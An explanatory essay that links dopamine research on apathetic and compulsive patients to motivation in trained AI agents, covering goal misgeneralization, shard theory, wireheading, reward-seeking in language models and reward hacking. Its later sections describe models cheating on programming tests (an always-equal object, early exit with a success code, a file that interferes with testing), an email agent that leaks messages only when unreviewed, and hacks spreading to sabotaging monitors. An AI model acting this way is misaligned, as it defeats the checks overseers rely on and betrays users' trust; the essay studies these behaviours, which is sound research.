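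KD relapsed between the two drugs. If levodopa had only helped him learn that guessing was rewarded, he should have remembered some of this four weeks later. Adam and colleagues therefore doubt that learning was the whole explanation, and suggest that dopamine also gave him the vigour to act. The relapse also makes practice an unlikely explanation. However, KD was only one patient, and the researchers describe a placebo test for the healthy volunteers but not for him.

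KD resembled the foraging robot with too little dopamine, which couldn't move even as its hunger number grew. His strokes had not destroyed everything he needed to pursue a reward, since a change in chemistry was enough to restore the behaviour.

### The athymhormic AI

In March 2005 a member of extropy-chat, a mailing list about future technology, drew a conclusion about machines from Habib's work. Rafal Smigrodzki (2005), in *The athymhormic AI*, wrote that he expected the first useful general AI to be athymhormic, "at least mildly so". He had argued the week before that an AI built as a pure "epistemic engine", meaning a system that only forms beliefs, would be unlikely to turn against its owners. His argument can be set out in five steps:

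1. People have complex circuitry whose job is to produce motivation and goals.
2. Damage to this circuitry can remove even the motivation to eat, but leave intelligence essentially normal when someone prompts the patient.
3. Intelligence and motivation are therefore separable, and a machine could have the first without the second.
4. A machine without the circuitry for motivation has little reason to turn against anyone.
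5. The first useful general AI will probably be a machine of this kind.

Smigrodzki's fifth step also depends on an unstated premise, that developers will build the intelligence first and find it useful before they add motivation. He contrasted his athymhormic AI with a "Friendly" AI, Yudkowsky's term for one that its developers deliberately give good goals. If Smigrodzki was right, the first general AI might be fairly safe even if nobody had worked out how to give it good goals.

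Yudkowsky (2005) replied in *The athymhormic AI* that thinking itself involves choices, because a mind has to decide what to think about, how much effort to spend on it, and which questions are worth answering. He said he didn't know how to build an efficient system for estimating probabilities in the real world without a part that weighs benefits against drawbacks. He argued that an AI without this part would be at such a disadvantage that it would either fail to compete or lose its athymhormia as it developed.

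He also suggested that if the patients can think normally when prompted, most people probably direct their thinking by instinct and not by deliberate goals. He wondered whether, if he became athymhormic himself, he would keep only the skills that had already become automatic, and so appear about as intelligent as he had been a year earlier. He thought evolution had given humans a jumble of separate mechanisms, so damage could disable the one for eating and spare the one for thinking, whereas a well-designed AI would use the same mechanism for both. He also asked whether, if it's unwise to generalise from healthy people to AI, it is much wiser to generalise from people with brain damage.

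The professor could answer questions, but he failed at card sorting, where he had to look for a rule himself. This gives Yudkowsky some support, though it isn't decisive, because the strokes may have directly damaged other loops through the caudate that contribute to reasoning. Smigrodzki still overrates the patients a little in the second step, because their normal scores depend on an examiner who chooses the question and keeps them working on it.

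### Testing the prediction

The chatbots of the early 2020s seem at first to support Smigrodzki's view. They were useful for a wide range of tasks, and like the professor, they answered a question and then did nothing until someone asked another.

But a chatbot waits for a different reason. The professor's brain was active the whole time he sat in silence, yet it produced no speech and, by his account, no thoughts. A chatbot's network doesn't run between messages, because the surrounding software starts it only when there is something to answer. Its silence is therefore not evidence that it lacks motivation. The relevant evidence is how the system behaves while it is running.

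Developers have also found it easy to supply the prompting. In a simple agent, a program runs the language model, carries out the action specified in the output, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the output indicates that the task is finished. The program does roughly what Mr. M's family did for him, but it can do so indefinitely and gives less direction. Mr. M's wife told him to come to dinner, whereas the program may only prompt the model to continue. The direction has to come from the user's first instruction and the tendencies the model acquired in training.

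Training can then build persistence into the model itself. If developers reward a model for completing long tasks, they strengthen whatever helped it finish, such as trying another method after an error. The OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 took many steps that nobody had asked for. So the athymhormia faded to some extent, as Yudkowsky expected, but this happened because developers wanted systems that could also work for hours without supervision. Chatbots were already useful, and were not too poor at thinking to compete.

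The remaining step is the fourth, the claim about safety. Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, still defends a related position in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He observes that every intelligence people had known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped their intuitions about intelligence. Those intuitions could mislead people into expecting hunger or ambition in a machine whose history gave it neither. But training could still create a drive that evolution didn't, and an agent can do damage while pursuing a user's goal, even without a drive of its own.

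Another weakness of the comparison with patients is that a lesion removes a drive that once existed, while a machine may never have had one. The professor acquired his knowledge during decades of getting up at three in the morning because he wanted to. Even if a brain works fairly well after losing its motivation, it doesn't follow that anyone could have developed the same abilities without motivation.

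Language models seem to have avoided this problem in a way that neither man discussed. They learn from text that motivated people wrote, which contains the results of much curiosity and effort. A model can learn to try a second approach to a proof because mathematicians do. It might have no drive to find proofs, much as Yudkowsky's automatic skills might outlast the desire that led him to practise them. Or it might have learned something close to a drive along with the method.

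Developers can still borrow a test from the clinic. They could give an agent a task, stop telling it to continue, and measure how long it keeps working. They could also leave it running without a task and see whether it starts one. KD's recovery suggests some caution about a negative result. KD did almost nothing at one dose of dopamine but found a job at another, and an agent that stays idle in one setup might similarly be persistent after a little more training.

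### Compulsions that begin with a drug

Ropinirole is a dopamine agonist, a drug that imitates dopamine at its receptors. Doctors prescribe these drugs mainly for Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine neurons die and movement becomes slow and stiff. Ropinirole restored KD's interest in ordinary life, but similar doses lead some people with Parkinson's to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Neurologists call these problems impulse-control disorders.

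The best-known estimate of how often this happens comes from the DOMINION study, which Weintraub and colleagues (2010) reported in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*. They assessed 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada and found at least one of the four disorders in 13.6%. Compulsive buying affected 5.7% of patients, gambling 5.0%, binge eating 4.3% and compulsive sexual behaviour 3.5%. Nearly 4% had more than one.

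Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had an impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9% of the others. If the drugs caused the whole gap, they would account for about six in ten of the cases among people taking them. A survey at one moment can't prove that they did, because patients who take agonists differ in other ways, such as being younger. It can also miss people who develop a disorder later or have already recovered. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) followed about 400 patients for up to five years and estimated that about half of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop a disorder over five years, compared with about 12% of those who never had.

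The clearest sign that the drug is responsible is that symptoms improve when doctors reduce it. *Long-term follow-up of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Mamikonyan et al., 2008) traced 15 patients after an average of more than two years. Twelve had stopped their agonist or cut the dose substantially, usually taking more levodopa instead. All twelve said their symptoms had improved, and ten no longer met the criteria for a disorder. The study was small and had no comparison group that stayed on the full dose. But people without Parkinson's who take the same drugs for restless legs develop the same compulsions, so the disease alone is unlikely to be the cause.

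Some patients become anxious or depressed and crave the drug when they stop taking it. Adam and colleagues also cite patients who became apathetic when doctors withdrew their dopamine drugs after brain surgery, and say that ropinirole could reverse this apathy.

### Learning from wins and losses

An influential explanation for why more dopamine would make someone keep betting starts from the opposite effects that bursts and dips of dopamine have on the direct and indirect pathways. Parkinson's disease leaves too little dopamine for strong bursts. A dopamine drug helps with that, but it also keeps stimulating the receptors when natural dopamine dips, so the brain may not register that an outcome was worse than expected.

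Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004), in *By Carrot or by Stick*, tested this with pairs of unfamiliar symbols. In the easiest pair, choosing symbol A was correct 80% of the time and choosing B only 20%. A person can learn this pair by finding out that A is good, that B is bad, or both. The researchers then paired A and B separately with other symbols. People who learned mainly from success should be better at choosing A, and people who learned mainly from failure should be better at avoiding B.

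Patients who had not taken their medication were better at avoiding B than at choosing A, while patients on medication showed the opposite pattern. Healthy people of a similar age did about equally well at both. The model had predicted this reversal, which a general improvement in alertness or memory would not easily explain.

A simple calculation shows how the bias could affect a gambler. Suppose every bet wins or loses £10, and the gambler keeps one running estimate of what a bet is worth. If wins and losses move the estimate equally, it settles at the true average. If wins count three times as much, a bet that wins 40% of the time settles where

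0.4 × 3 × (10 − V) = 0.6 × (V + 10)

which gives V = 3.3, although the bet really loses £2 on average. The table shows what happens for two bets.

| Chance of winning | Equal weights | Wins count triple | Losses count triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −£2.00 | +£3.30 | −£6.40 |
| 60% | +£2.00 | +£6.40 | −£3.30 |

If wins count triple, the gambler keeps making a losing bet no matter how long the losses go on. The same person turns down a profitable bet if losses count triple instead. An observer could mistake this for apathy, though the person may want the money as much as ever.

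The optimistic and pessimistic estimates of dopamine neurons with different biases could balance each other. A drug that weakens every dip in dopamine would push all the estimates in the same direction.

This explains why losses might fail to put someone off, but it explains less of the rest of the disorder. Most patients in the DOMINION study who took agonists had no compulsion, and the risk was higher among younger patients and those with a family history of gambling problems. Agonists may therefore amplify tendencies that people already have. It is also unclear how much of the effect is on learning. In Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly's experiment, patients were either on or off medication throughout, so the medication could have changed how they learned or how they later used what they had learned.

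Shiner and colleagues (2012) separated dopamine's effects on learning and performance in *Dopamine and performance in a reinforcement learning task*. Medication during learning made no difference, but patients who were on medication during the later test chose better. KD's relapse without levodopa also suggests an immediate effect on performance. Both effects could contribute to compulsive gambling, since the drug could make the betting shop more attractive now and could also have kept patients from learning from past losses. If biased learning were the only cause, patients who reduced the dose would still overestimate the value of gambling and would need to lose more bets before they recovered.

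### Agents that learn more from success

Developers often weight success and failure unequally, sometimes without intending to. In one common method, they collect many attempts at a task, throw away the failures and train the model to imitate the rest. This is an extreme version of the medicated patient's bias, because failures have no direct effect on what the model learns.

Training only on successes doesn't necessarily make an agent reckless. Methods that fail more often appear less often among the successes, so training still favours reliable ones. But all failures count the same, however harmful they are. Suppose an agent can tidy a user's files in two ways. The fast way works 90% of the time, but half of its failures delete something important. The careful way works 80% of the time and never deletes anything important. If the agent starts by using each equally often, and each round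 of training copies the mix of methods among the successes, the fast way will account for 53% of attempts after one round and 76% after ten. The training data leaves out the attempts that deleted important files, so it doesn't show that the fast way is more dangerous.

Penalties that are too heavy could produce the opposite fault. An agent that loses much more for a mistake than it gains for a success may stop early or decline tasks it could have done, like the gambler who refuses a good bet. Someone who saw only its inactivity might call it unmotivated and try to fix it by increasing the reward for success. It would be better to check the agent's estimates first and, if it has learned that attempts usually end badly, to lower the penalty for mistakes.

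Developers can look for either bias with a version of the symbol test. They would train an agent on pairs of options with known success rates, then offer the best and worst options in new pairs. An agent that reliably picks the best but can't avoid the worst has learned mainly from success. The test could show how training has distorted the agent's expectations of success, but it doesn't measure what the agent wants.

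### One setting for the whole brain

Athymhormia and compulsive gambling do not seem to be two ends of a single scale set by dopamine. KD's response to ropinirole fits such a scale, since he moved from one part of it towards the other. But the review *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes patients who have apathy and an impulse-control disorder at the same time, which a single scale could not explain because a patient would have to be too low and too high on it at once. The review also reports that the severity of apathy does not depend on the dose of medication.

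One common explanation is that the disease destroys the dopamine supply to the upper striatum, which is important for movement, earlier than the supply to the lower striatum, which is more closely involved with reward. The drug reaches the whole brain, so a dose that is right for the upper striatum may be too much for the lower striatum, which was less short of dopamine.

When a patient starts gambling, a doctor can lower the drug dose, and the problem often fades. A trained network may have no control even this crude. During training, developers can change how strongly the whole network learns from success or failure. That setting has no effect once training stops, and what the network learned remains spread across a very large number of connection strengths. A developer who finds a habit like the patient's in a finished model can't undo it by lowering the weight on past successes, and usually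 has to train the model again.

Some settings do affect a language model while it runs. Temperature, for example, controls how random its choice of words is. Raising it makes unlikely words more common, but it doesn't make the model weigh gains more heavily than losses or become more willing to start work. Researchers can also change some features of a model's behaviour, such as its tone, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. This is closer to giving a drug, but they first have to find a suitable pattern, and training may not have produced one for motivation in general.

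The foraging robot had such a dial because its designers used the same dopamine value in every channel. To show that a trained agent has an equivalent, researchers would need to find one internal change that makes it more or less persistent across unrelated tasks without impairing its ability to answer direct questions. If each task needed a different change, the agent's persistence would consist of separate habits, and no single adjustment could make it athymhormic.

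## Game-playing agents that learned a goal other than the rewarded one

The professor and the gambler had drives before strokes or drugs changed them, but an agent trained from scratch starts with none, and its developers usually supply only a reward. Two experiments with simple video games show that such an agent can learn to pursue something other than what earned the reward.

### The agent that ran past the coin

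In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a large set of computer-generated levels. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

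The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still got past the monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to use them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but running to the right had earned exactly as much in training as seeking the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

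Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, only slightly more often than a crude program that just moved right and sometimes jumped, which got it in 55.5% because the coin often lay in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

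Langosco and colleagues checked whether their agent's actor and critic had learned the same thing. The critic gave its highest values near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. If the actor had been following the critic, the agent should have stopped at the wall, where the value was highest. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept going. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value being at the wall. Someone who used the critic's estimates to infer the agent's goal would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

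More varied training largely solves the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere in a level. Armstrong and colleagues instead used a proprietary method that let the agent look at 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward there. The method produced two guesses about what the reward was for, and a person chose between them. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin 71.7% of the time.

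Both remedies require someone to know what to vary or which guess to choose. That is easy when the choice is between a coin and a wall, but harder when nobody has thought of the alternative goal.

### A pull towards cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the inner workings of one of these agents, a network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny compared with today's language models. The agent had trained on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

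In the test mazes the cheese could be anywhere. The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71% of them. They could predict with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using only three distances in each maze. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. Straight-line distance would not affect an agent that only minimized steps. The sight of nearby cheese seemed to attract the agent, a little as the smell of food attracts a hungry animal.

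About halfway through the network, the activity consists of 128 grids of numbers. Mini and colleagues found 11 grids in which high numbers marked the position of the cheese. When they changed one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage to 5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 grids, so other parts of the network probably represented the cheese's position too.

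In another test, they recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze and took the difference, which they call a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner worked only when added, which strengthened the agent's tendency to go there. If these vectors controlled the strength of a want, as the hunger number did in the foraging robot, both adding and subtracting them should have changed the agent's behavior.

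Mini and colleagues also found that subtracting the cheese vector was often equivalent to stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. The maze edits therefore seem closer to hiding cheese from a mouse than to feeding the mouse until it is full. Either would stop the mouse from walking towards the cheese, but only feeding would change its hunger. In the salt experiment, by contrast, the injection changed the rat's body, while the lever looked the same as before.

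The network also had no memory from one step to the next. It had learned something like a goal, but because it computed each move only from the current picture of the maze, its attraction to cheese could not grow, as hunger does, with the time since it last found any.

### Values as circuits reinforced in context

Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study, had already proposed a theory that predicts this kind of mixture. He and Quintin Pope call it shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, describes shards as influences on decisions, formed through reinforcement and active in particular contexts. When a friend smiles, for example, a person's reward circuitry strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet or tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts become a lasting influence in favour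 of friendship.

*Shard Theory*, an overview, describes a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar triggers innate circuitry that strengthens whatever computations have just become active, making them more likely to run in similar situations. *shard theory is it true for humans* describes a baby who likes juice and learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to find it, and eventually to work out where it might be. By that stage the shard can influence plans as well as reflexes.

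Several shards can be active at once and support different plans, which sounds much like the competition that Redgrave and colleagues place in the basal ganglia. Some critics complain that the theory gives new names to ideas neuroscientists already had. The maze agent fits the theory, because it pursued two goals and the layout of the maze helped determine which one it followed. But this is only weak evidence that the theory describes people, since training had rewarded the agent only when the cheese was in the corner.

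The salt-deprived rats are harder to explain, because every reinforcement involving the salt lever should have strengthened their avoidance of it. A defender could use Byrnes's suggestion that the rats had already learned about salt from ordinary meals. If that is wrong, the rats seem to have an innate rule about something they had to learn to predict. Pope and Turner doubt that genes can encode many such rules, because genes can't specify where in the brain a learned concept will be stored. Byrnes's proposal avoids this problem by having a separate system learn which cortical activity predicts the taste of salt.

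### Does training with reward make an agent want reward?

Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that, contrary to a common assumption, an agent trained to get reward will not necessarily want reward. For example, when someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Most of these thoughts are about pizza, friends and shops, and unless the person was also thinking about their reward circuitry, there is no thought about reward to strengthen.

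Turner then imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot later works out what the button does. It has been reinforced for clearing rubbish, not for pursuing the button, so he sees no reason for it to seize the button. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would turn it into an agent that cares about buttons and no longer clears rubbish. He thinks this is why people usually don't try to stimulate their own reward systems directly.

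Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, for example, training also favours agents that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want food, friends and love.

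CoinRun supports Turner's view that a trained agent need not have reward as its goal, but it doesn't test the most important case, a more capable agent that might understand how its developers train it. The CoinRun agent saw only images of the game and had no obvious way to represent its reward as something separate from the game.

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported an experiment that seems to favour the opposite view. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and gave each rat a lever that delivered a brief electric current. When the electrode was in certain places, rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, and they soon stopped when the researchers switched off the current. In later experiments by other researchers, some rats that had only a short time to eat each day spent that time pressing for stimulation and starved. AI researchers use "wireheading"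 for the machine equivalent, in which an agent acts directly on its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to encourage.

The prediction-error formula may explain why such stimulation is so powerful. Food that the animal fully expects produces almost no error, but a current that acts directly on the dopamine system might add a fixed error every time. If that error is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5, each press raises the lever's value by 0.25. After 40 presses the value is 10, and the rule sets no upper limit. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that addictive drugs have a similar effect. An AI agent that only replaced its reward with a large number would not see values grow without limit, because its critic would learn to expect that number.

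Olds and Milner's rats show that an animal can come to work for stimulation of its reward system once it has experienced it. Turner accepts that the same could happen in machines. If an AI presses its reward button while exploring, training will make it more likely to press it again, so he suggests keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict what pressing it would do. The case he has in mind is closer to a person who refuses heroin after hearing what it does than to the rats, which didn't know about the current before they experienced it.

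There are better reasons to think that a capable agent could come to seek reward. Turner later limited his argument to methods that adjust an agent's actions directly, without planning. An agent that compares plans by predicting their reward could favour the button without having pressed it, if it understood that the button produces reward. Turner also noted that variety in training matters. Working out what earns reward could help with any task, from mazes to sonnets, so every task could strengthen it, whereas finding cheese helps only in mazes.

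Language models also pose a problem for his argument, because they learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it, so training may already have thoughts about reward to strengthen. Turner has since said that this makes him less sceptical than he was in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce an agent that cares mainly about its reward signal. He also conceded in the original essay that most people would probably choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one.

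Pope points out that an agent that doesn't want reward might still take control of the reward button, to stop anyone from changing its values. The difference in motive might not matter much to the person holding the button.

### Motives that training cannot tell apart

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed a way to compare these predictions. They start with cognitive patterns, computations inside an AI that influence its actions, such as a motive or a rule of thumb. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward, and loses influence when that behaviour earns less than the alternatives. Predicting an AI's motives therefore means asking which patterns would have led to behaviour that increased their own influence.

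Several very different motives can produce well-rewarded behaviour. An AI might want reward itself. It might want power later on, and earn reward now so that training doesn't change it. Or it might have a collection of narrower motives that together produce this behaviour, which is close to what shard theory predicts. If all of these lead to the same actions in training, reward doesn't favour one over another, and the motives the AI ends up with depend largely on which patterns were there at the start or were easiest for training to find.

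Suppose an agent playing CoinRun has two motives, to reach the right-hand end and to reach the coin. They begin with 90% and 10% of the influence over what the agent does. After each round of training, each motive's share is multiplied by the average reward the agent gets by following it, and the shares are then rescaled to add up to 100%. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both motives lead to the same reward, so the shares are still 90% and 10% after a million rounds. When the coin is moved, the agent mostly runs past it.

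If the coin is in a random place in 2% of the levels, running right still gets it about 55% of the time in those levels, as Armstrong and colleagues' crude program did. If seeking the coin always succeeds, running right earns only 0.9% less reward overall. But this loss accumulates, so the two motives have equal shares after about 245 rounds, and seeking the coin has 91% after 500. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows how a few unusual levels can have a large effect.

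Moving the coin does not reveal whether an agent wants the coin or the reward. The table adds a situation that does.

| Situation | Wants the right-hand end | Wants the coin | Wants reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right, as in training | Runs right | Runs right | Runs right |
| Coin in the middle | Runs past the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Agent learns that only a switch at the start now gives reward | Runs right | Goes to the coin | Presses the switch |

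The last test depends on changing what the agent believes about its reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did something similar with versions of OpenAI's o3 language model saved during a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents claiming that the program grading the model rewarded completing tasks, and another copy on documents claiming that it rewarded honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

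A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader influenced the later version much more. This is evidence against a simple picture in which training only strengthens thoughts about the task. But Højmark and colleagues note that their definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake, which is the kind Turner's claim was about, and one that uses approval to protect another goal.

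Some pairs of motives are harder to tell apart than these. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, imagine an email agent that must never disclose private messages. It complies while someone reviews its traffic, but once the review stops, it forwards a few messages to rescue a stalled negotiation. An agent that always complies would behave the same way in every episode that developers score, so training would update both agents identically. Developers can correct the CoinRun agent by scoring levels with the coin elsewhere, but they can't correct the email agent this way because it discloses messages only when no one is scoring it.

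Good behaviour in scored episodes can't show whether an agent always complies or complies only under review. This doesn't mean that training will produce the second kind. Baum and colleagues say that a preference for simple solutions would favour the agent that always complies, while a tendency to reuse existing abilities could favour the other.

### When a means becomes an end

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The researchers then reversed the proportions. The agent often went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. It sometimes even got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys displayed in a corner to show how many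 it held.

Keys were useful only for opening chests. The agent came across keys more often than it opened chests, and in training, collecting them almost always helped it earn reward. It didn't need to represent keys as a means to an end, because valuing them for their own sake worked just as well.

Animals sometimes do much the same with cues for food. The rats in the salt experiment nibbled a metal lever that came before sugar water, although nibbling it had no effect. In 1961, Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, described a case in which similar behavior delayed the food. They had taught a raccoon to put coins in a box in return for food. When it had to deposit two coins, it held on to them and rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes. The coins had apparently become attractive in some of the ways food is, and the raccoon treated them rather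 like something to eat.

The coins resemble the keys only in part. The raccoon's rubbing looks like an innate way of handling food that spread to the coins, whereas the maze agent had no innate behaviour. The raccoon would also presumably have lost interest in the coins once it was full, but the agent could not become full.

Developers can also mistake a means for an end when they build the reward, before the agent learns anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers an AI assistant that learns what a person wants by watching her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. Common methods for learning rewards from human choices don't separate these explanations, so they can assign a high reward to something that is valuable only for what it leads to.

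The paper analyses a world with three situations, which we can picture as an ordinary day, a day in a ticket queue and a concert. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day in the queue is worth -1 and the concert is worth 100. Tickets go on sale about once every 100 days. Someone who queues for a day, goes to the concert and then waits for the next sale gains 99 over about 102 days, or 0.97 a day.

Now suppose the assistant sees how keen she is to join the queue and wrongly concludes that queueing is worth 5. By its calculation, going to the concert brings 105 over 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while staying in the queue for ever brings 5 a day. So it never leaves the queue, and she loses 1 every day, the worst possible result. The error in the learned reward was small compared with the value of the concert, but the assistant counted it again every day.

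Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, even slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst result if the final reward is large and rare enough. They expect similar trouble wherever people can rarely reach what they really want but can easily stay at a step on the way to it. They acknowledge that their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real systems.

In Barto's terms, this method copies the output of a person's adaptive critic into the fixed part of the machine's critic. If the concerts stopped, the person's high estimate of the queue's value would fall, just as the tone's value fell when the sugar water stopped, but the assistant's reward for queueing would stay the same.

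### Selecting a motive and selecting an action

Both the basal ganglia and training select, but the basal ganglia choose an action for the moment, while training changes a network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, over many episodes. When the walker at the street corner turns left, the plan to turn right remains intact and could be chosen tomorrow. In training, a motive that repeatedly leads to lower reward can weaken until it disappears.

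Training is therefore more like dopamine's lasting effect on connections in the striatum than like the gate that releases an action. The brain does both in the same place, often within seconds of each other, so they are easy to confuse. But in the maze agent, training set the weights over 200 million steps and then stopped. After that, the fixed network chose between the cheese and the corner at each fork.

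Behaviours that need the same body have to compete for it, but two motives don't have to compete during training if they lead to the same action. Each time the maze agent reached cheese in the top-right corner, the reward could strengthen its attraction to both the cheese and the corner. The two attractions conflicted only when the cheese was somewhere else.

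## Language models trained with rewards

The maze agent learned all its goals from a single reward. A chatbot is trained with rewards only after its network has learned from a vast amount of human writing.

### Imitation, then reinforcement

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers show it books, news, forums and fiction, and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues explain in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) why this teaches a network about motives. A desperate character makes different choices from a calm one, so a network that can work out how a character feels will predict the story better.

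In the second stage, post-training, developers teach the model to write the replies of one character, an AI assistant. They can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model falls back on what it learned about people. Sofroniew and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, compare the model to a novelist writing a character. An assistant could therefore behave like an anxious employee without being trained to.

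Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, which can strengthen a behavior only if the model already does it occasionally. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on about 70,000 invented documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. The models then cheated, though very rarely unless the prompt encouraged it. Without the documents, they never cheated. The researchers then rewarded the models for passing tests that were vulnerable to these tricks. Both models from the Olmo family learned to cheat regularly, while OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models did not. The Olmo models first picked up the tricks by imitating the documents, and reward then made cheating a habit.

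### One update from eight answers

Golechha and colleagues used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model answers the same question several times and training compares the answers with one another. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem. A grader gives a reward of 1 to each program that passes the tests and 0 to the rest, and two pass. Each answer then gets an advantage:

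advantage = (reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The two successful answers each have an advantage of about 1.73, and the six failures each have an advantage of about −0.58. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful answers more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

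Suppose that both successful programs cheated by storing the expected outputs, while the six failures were honest attempts. The grader checks only whether the tests pass, so training reinforces the cheating just as it would reinforce a correct solution. If a single adjustable number controls how often the model cheats, and the learning rate is 1, this update raises the chance of cheating from 25% to about 34%. Real updates are much smaller and affect a very large number of weights, but training makes many of them.

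While the model writes, its input is the question and whatever it has written so far. The reward is a score that comes afterwards and affects only the weights. Unlike a rat tasting sugar water, the model never receives its reward as an input. It can learn about the reward only indirectly, for example from text about how developers train models or from signs that a program will check its work.

GRPO also has no critic. The group's mean reward partly replaces one, because comparing an answer's reward with the mean shows whether the answer did better than expected. The advantage therefore resembles the reward prediction error found in dopamine recordings. But the training program calculates a new mean for each group and never learns to predict the value of a situation. If all eight answers fail, the model can't learn from the differences between them, and Golechha and colleagues skip such groups.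 The mouse in the earlier example, by contrast, learned a great deal from a single missing drink.

### Where the comparison with an animal fails

An animal's basic wants come from its body and its evolutionary history. A language model learns from text in which people describe their wants, so even before it is trained with rewards, it can write as if it had almost any human want. For example, it can describe thirst convincingly without needing water. A model's statements about its desires are therefore weak evidence that it has them, and even weaker evidence that rewards created them.

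Reward also normally stops when developers release the model. A rat keeps learning throughout its life, so a cue that no longer predicts food can stop attracting it. A released model's weights don't change in response to its conversations, so if it learned during training to please a grader, that disposition won't fade just because the grader is gone.

A language model also has no body to regulate. The salt-deprived rats approached the lever because their sodium had fallen, but a model has no such level to keep within limits. The text in its context is what changes during a task, so anything like hunger would have to rise and fall with that text.

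### Reward hacking that spreads

Training can still create new dispositions. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned reward hacking in the company's own training exercises also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly because they didn't have Claude's weights or the exercises, so Golechha and colleagues rebuilt it with open models.

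Their programming exercises allowed three tricks. A program could return an object that tests as equal to any expected answer, exit early with the code that signals success, or add a file that interferes with the testing software. In one version, the researchers described the tricks in the prompt and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In the other version, the model had learned about the tricks only from the invented documents. The researchers then gave the models six tests of wider misbehaviour, including whether they would disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The table shows some of the worse results.

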